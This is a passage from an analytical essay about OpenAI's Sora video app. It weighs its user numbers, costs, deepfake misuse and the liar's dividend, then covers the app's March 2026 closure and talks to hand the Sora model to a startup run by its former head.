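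Mowshowitz replied that they very obviously had, though he allowed that they had saved others and said he could only presume the overall effect was negative. Both men may be right, because they were measuring different things. A chatbot that helps to wreck somebody's marriage does severe, visible harm to a few people. A feed that takes an hour a day from hundreds of millions of people may do more harm in total, even if none of them has a dramatic story to tell. Yudkowsky's test would miss most of the harm done by such a feed. Mowshowitz added that the comparison left out the biggest dangers of AI, which had nothing to do with how individuals spent their time.

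Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the world had probably "declared victory too early" in deciding that fears about AI and elections were overblown. The main evidence for that view came from the 2024 elections, before OpenAI released a much better image generator that people promptly used for propaganda. Aaron Rodericks, head of trust and safety at the social network Bluesky, told NPR that a made-up story about an immigrant or a politician could now come with believable video, and that most people wouldn't be able to tell it was fake.

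Mowshowitz was less worried, because he thinks misinformation is mainly a problem of demand. People who want to believe something bad about the other side will accept a crude fake or a false caption, so a more realistic video changes little. That seems right for committed partisans. The argument is weaker for people who had no strong view and would have dismissed a crude fake, and it doesn't cover scams, where the victim never wanted to believe anything in particular.

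He was more concerned that people would stop believing real videos, and had started to doubt the clips he saw online. Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, told NPR that this "baseline erosion of trust" worried her more than a deepfake swinging an election. When anyone could have faked a video, a politician caught on camera can claim it is fake. Researchers call this result of lost trust the liar's dividend.

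OpenAI's watermarks were supposed to help with this, but their coverage was incomplete from the start. A company spokesperson told Field that paying ChatGPT Pro users might get videos from Sora's website without the visible mark, and her colleagues had already seen many unmarked clips, apparently from Sora, on other platforms. Better marking would help people spot Sora's fakes, but it wouldn't do much about the liar's dividend, because a missing watermark doesn't prove that a video is real.

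## What the app's short life showed about the points in dispute

### Paying for AGI research

The app topped Apple's App Store within a week, although new users needed an invitation, and Axios noted that it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Many users then left. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, cited data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that the worldwide user count peaked at about a million soon after the launch and later fell below 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, specifies that these were daily users.

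Other estimates are higher because they cover longer periods. Fast Company Middle East cited an estimate of just over a million weekly users in early 2026, when about 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. In *Why Sora failed*, the business research firm Sacra put monthly users at about 5 million and reported that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. If Sacra's monthly figure and Similarweb's later daily figure are both roughly right, the average user opened the app on about three days a month.

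The app made only $1.4 million, according to PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026). That total may leave out developers' payments for the model and the ChatGPT subscriptions some people bought to make longer clips.

Estimates of the running costs differ by a factor of fifteen. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, while Sacra estimated that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day generating videos. Sacra put the cost of a ten-second clip at about $1.30. At that price, $15 million buys more than 11 million clips a day, or about a dozen for every daily user at the app's peak. A million dollars buys about 770,000, or one or two per user in the later months. The higher estimate might fit the first rush, but the lower one is easier to believe for most of the app's life.

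Even on the lower estimate, everything the app earned would have covered about a day and a half of its losses, so it didn't help pay for AGI research. The app's losses were small by OpenAI's standards, though. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) reported an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $120 million a day.

Chips were the bigger problem. Sacra estimated that each clip took about 40 minutes of one chip's time, so 770,000 clips a day would keep roughly 21,000 chips busy around the clock. The total is a rough guess because it combines numbers from two sources. Altman had publicly played down Sora's share of compute, but researchers at OpenAI could see the split on an internal dashboard. Jin and Toonkel reported that some were surprised by how much the Sora team got, since video tools made little money and did nothing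 to improve the company's language models.

By March 2026 OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. It was behind Anthropic in that market and was preparing to go public. The Sora team was about to start training another video model, for use in ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the training after working out the cost. On 24 March the company announced that it would close the app, the Sora website and the service that let developers use the Sora model. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), flashy, unprofitable products were bound to go first ahead of a share sale.

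The closure also ended a December 2025 deal in which Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora videos, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer. The deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, and included no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). It collapsed before users could make anything with the characters, as 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood* noted, and no money changed hands. Many Disney executives heard about the closure less than an hour before the public did. Altman said the following week that the two companies were still looking for ways to work together, but Jin and Toonkel had already described the relationship as effectively dormant.

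None of this proves that launching the app was a mistake, because a reasonable risk can still end in failure. A team had built the app quickly, and ChatGPT had shown how fast a new kind of product could become popular. At $1 million a day, the app lost about $200 million before it closed, which may have been a fair price for a small chance at another ChatGPT. OpenAI also stopped fairly soon once the app was doing badly.

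The app was a reasonable experiment, but its business plan is harder to defend. OpenAI could have estimated the cost of a clip before the launch, but it gave clips away without knowing who would eventually pay for them. Under those terms, more users meant bigger losses, so the app could have become hugely popular and still not have paid for any research.

### Watching and making

The later estimates count users and downloads without separating people who made videos from people who only watched, so they can't be compared with Peebles's early claim that 70% of users were creating videos. Mowshowitz was right that the novelty would wear off, but the estimates can't confirm his more specific prediction that people would stop making videos.

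The decline suggests that most people didn't find the feed addictive, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's design principles worked, since people may have found the videos boring. A small group could also have been scrolling for hours while everyone else left. Because the feed didn't stay popular, OpenAI never had to show that it could run a popular feed without optimising for engagement.

People watched many Sora videos on other platforms. *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) described the typical Sora video as made in the app and then spread to TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook. Sacra likewise thought that AI videos found their audience on Instagram and TikTok, with their billions of users each. OpenAI's scrolling reminders and limits for teenagers had no effect there. The app partly became a free tool for making videos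 for the same kind of feeds that Altman had criticised.

OpenAI announced the closure six days before Altman's six-month test of users' satisfaction was due. It gave compute and focus as its reasons, so the closure didn't fulfill his promise to discontinue the app if it failed the test. The closure didn't break the promise either, because the app stayed open for almost four weeks after the six months were up, long enough to ask users how they felt about it.

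Some news stories presented the closure as a stand against addiction. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, wrote that OpenAI shut the app to avoid adding addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. The story drew on Altman's interview for the podcast *Mostly Human*, but his published remarks don't go that far. In the quotes released by the podcast's distributor, iHeartMedia, in *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), he said "It's all about compute". He then said OpenAI had earlier considered moving Sora into ChatGPT, but that this "would have put a series of incentives on us" and led to decisions "to win that we just didn't want to make".

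Altman cited incentives to explain why OpenAI hadn't put Sora into ChatGPT. In Jin and Toonkel's less flattering account, the company planned to keep selling video through ChatGPT but dropped the idea after looking at the cost. Both reasons may have mattered. Altman's remark comes close to Zeff's argument about the incentives of running a feed.

Addiction came up again in July, when Altman told the *Relentless* podcast that he had got hooked on TikTok while studying it for Sora. According to *OpenAI奥特曼自曝沉迷短视频* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, he meant to watch for ten minutes before bed, but one night he watched for an hour, and one Saturday he spent about three hours on the sofa with it. He eventually deleted TikTok. The headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also claims that OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason, but the article's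 summary says that Sora used too much compute.

The headline is almost certainly wrong. In a Chinese transcript of the interview (闻乐 and 文婷, 2026, *奥特曼也逃不过刷TikTok上瘾，Sora背后最抓马的一段来了*), Altman says that OpenAI dropped projects like Sora after its coding agents improved, so that it could concentrate chips and people on those agents. The timing doesn't fit either. Altman was using TikTok while OpenAI was developing Sora, so he apparently knew how strongly such a feed pulls people in before he launched one.

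His language about short videos has since become harsher. In September 2026 he called them "dangerous", though not "inherently evil", and said he wouldn't let his own children near them, according to *‘I wouldn’t let my kids near that’* (Kresak, 2026). Mowshowitz had set much the same family test for Sora.

### Getting used to fake video

The app's first months went badly for people whose faces or characters others wanted to use. OpenAI had blocked text prompts for public figures, but this evidently didn't protect those who had died. Users made a clip of Martin Luther King Jr. announcing his dream of a new season of the video game Fortnite, and similar clips of Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers.

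OpenAI changed its rules as the complaints came in. Ortutay and O'Brien give the sequence:

- **Early October 2025.** Days after the launch, OpenAI announced its first big changes. It said that "overmoderation is super frustrating" for users but that it had to be conservative while the world was still adjusting.
- **16 October.** It agreed with King's family to prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while it worked on better safeguards.
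- **20 October.** It reached an agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies.
- **Early November.** It answered a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and several game makers, and said it had put guardrails in place against generating well-known characters without the copyright owners' consent. In the same week it released the Android version in several Asian countries, including Japan.

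Other victims had no estate or union to complain for them. The filters blocked nudity, but 404 Media found many Sora videos that showed women being strangled. It later reported that people also used the app to make fake videos of undocumented immigrants being arrested. Aaron Rodericks of Bluesky had warned of something similar at the launch.

On 11 November Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 and sent a copy of its letter to Congress. It accused the company of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing unsafe products to market to beat competitors. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, was most worried about democracy, because he thought that in politics people remember the first video they see even if it turns out to be fake. He also said OpenAI was "willing to release something and apologize afterwards" and responded mainly to outrage from a few famous people.

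Branch's complaint is a serious problem for the argument that OpenAI had to release the app to learn. The company didn't need millions of users to find out that some people would make videos of violence against women, and it knew from testing its filters before the launch that some violent content got through. It also wasn't hard to guess that people would make fun of dead celebrities, though film studios' reactions may have been hard to predict.

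The fear that OpenAI's protections would weaken didn't come true in the app's short life. The rules on likenesses and copyright got stricter, and the company announced more safety tools two days before the closure, according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. That may be because the pressure from rights holders was stronger than any pressure to grow. OpenAI might have loosened its protections if the app had survived long enough to need advertisers.

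It's much harder to say whether the release helped the public adjust. One critic told The Verge that Sora had "normalized" a world where people are unsure about what they see in their feeds, whether it's comedy or war footage from Iran. BHRRC's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, a collection of civil society reactions, quotes his conclusion that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone." Altman could reply that this uncertainty is the adjustment he wanted, since people ought to be less sure about video when anyone can fake it.

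Researchers could settle part of this by showing people a mix of real and fake clips and comparing the results with tests from before the launch. They would need both kinds because someone who has learned to doubt everything will catch more fakes but also reject more real footage. The results would support Altman if people got better at telling the two apart, but would support the critics who worried about the liar's dividend if people only became more suspicious.

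The closure didn't give the public much of a break from AI video. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* noted that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, continued with their own video models. This fits the anonymous engineer's view that someone else would have released such a product, although it can't show whether they would have done so as soon.

### Research after the app

OpenAI kept the Sora researchers and their world simulation work, now aimed at robotics, which Altman described to staff as a longer-term bet. If OpenAI thought this research could continue without the app, users' clips were probably never very important to the research. The research was still affected, though, because OpenAI cancelled the training run that would have produced the team's next video model.

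The damage to the rest of OpenAI's research is hard to measure. The Sora team belonged to a world simulation group that worked separately from the researchers behind ChatGPT, and it was so secretive that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. That probably limited how much it distracted other people. But it still used the same supply of chips, and OpenAI eventually objected to that.

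Altman said OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", according to Business Today's *“I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora*. Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman breaks silence on shutting down Sora* reported that he compared shutting down Sora to the time of GPT-3, an early language model, when OpenAI also stopped other projects because something important was about to work. He still described the decision as a close call, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI, Disney*.

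A company spokeswoman gave Jin and Toonkel a different explanation, saying OpenAI was directing compute to wherever it drove "the most long-term economic value". The two explanations overlap, because a good coding agent can both earn money and speed up AI research. But some of Sora's chips were going to other products, which would matter to anyone who shared Jan Leike's complaint about shiny products.

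Shakeel Hashim's prediction about Anthropic's narrower focus has held up so far, since six months later OpenAI was cutting Sora partly to catch up with Anthropic in coding. But Sora was only one of OpenAI's many projects at the time, so it can't fully explain why OpenAI was behind. Cal Newport's inference that OpenAI had lost faith in its technology has held up less well, because OpenAI gave up the app to build automated researchers, although it also had reason to sound confident because it wants to sell shares.

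There is little sign that the feed itself drove researchers away. Jin and Toonkel found that some employees who tried the app before the launch feared for OpenAI's brand and others for safety, but didn't report that anyone had resigned over it. The clearest departure was that of Peebles, who ran Sora. Meta had tried to hire him in 2025, but OpenAI kept him with a raise and soon gave him a bigger role that included the new app. He left after OpenAI had decided to close the app.

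By September 2026 Peebles was starting a company with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models for film-makers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. OpenAI had scheduled developers' access to Sora 2 to end on 24 September. Less than three weeks after that date, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let Peebles's company take over Sora, adapt it and sell it as a professional tool.

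OpenAI would get shares in the new company in return, according to *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's summary of the report. The deal would suit the critics who had admired the model but disliked the feed. It would also take Sora back to film-makers, the niche audience the app was supposed to help it outgrow. As of mid-October, neither side had commented publicly, and they hadn't settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers it would need to run Sora on its own.
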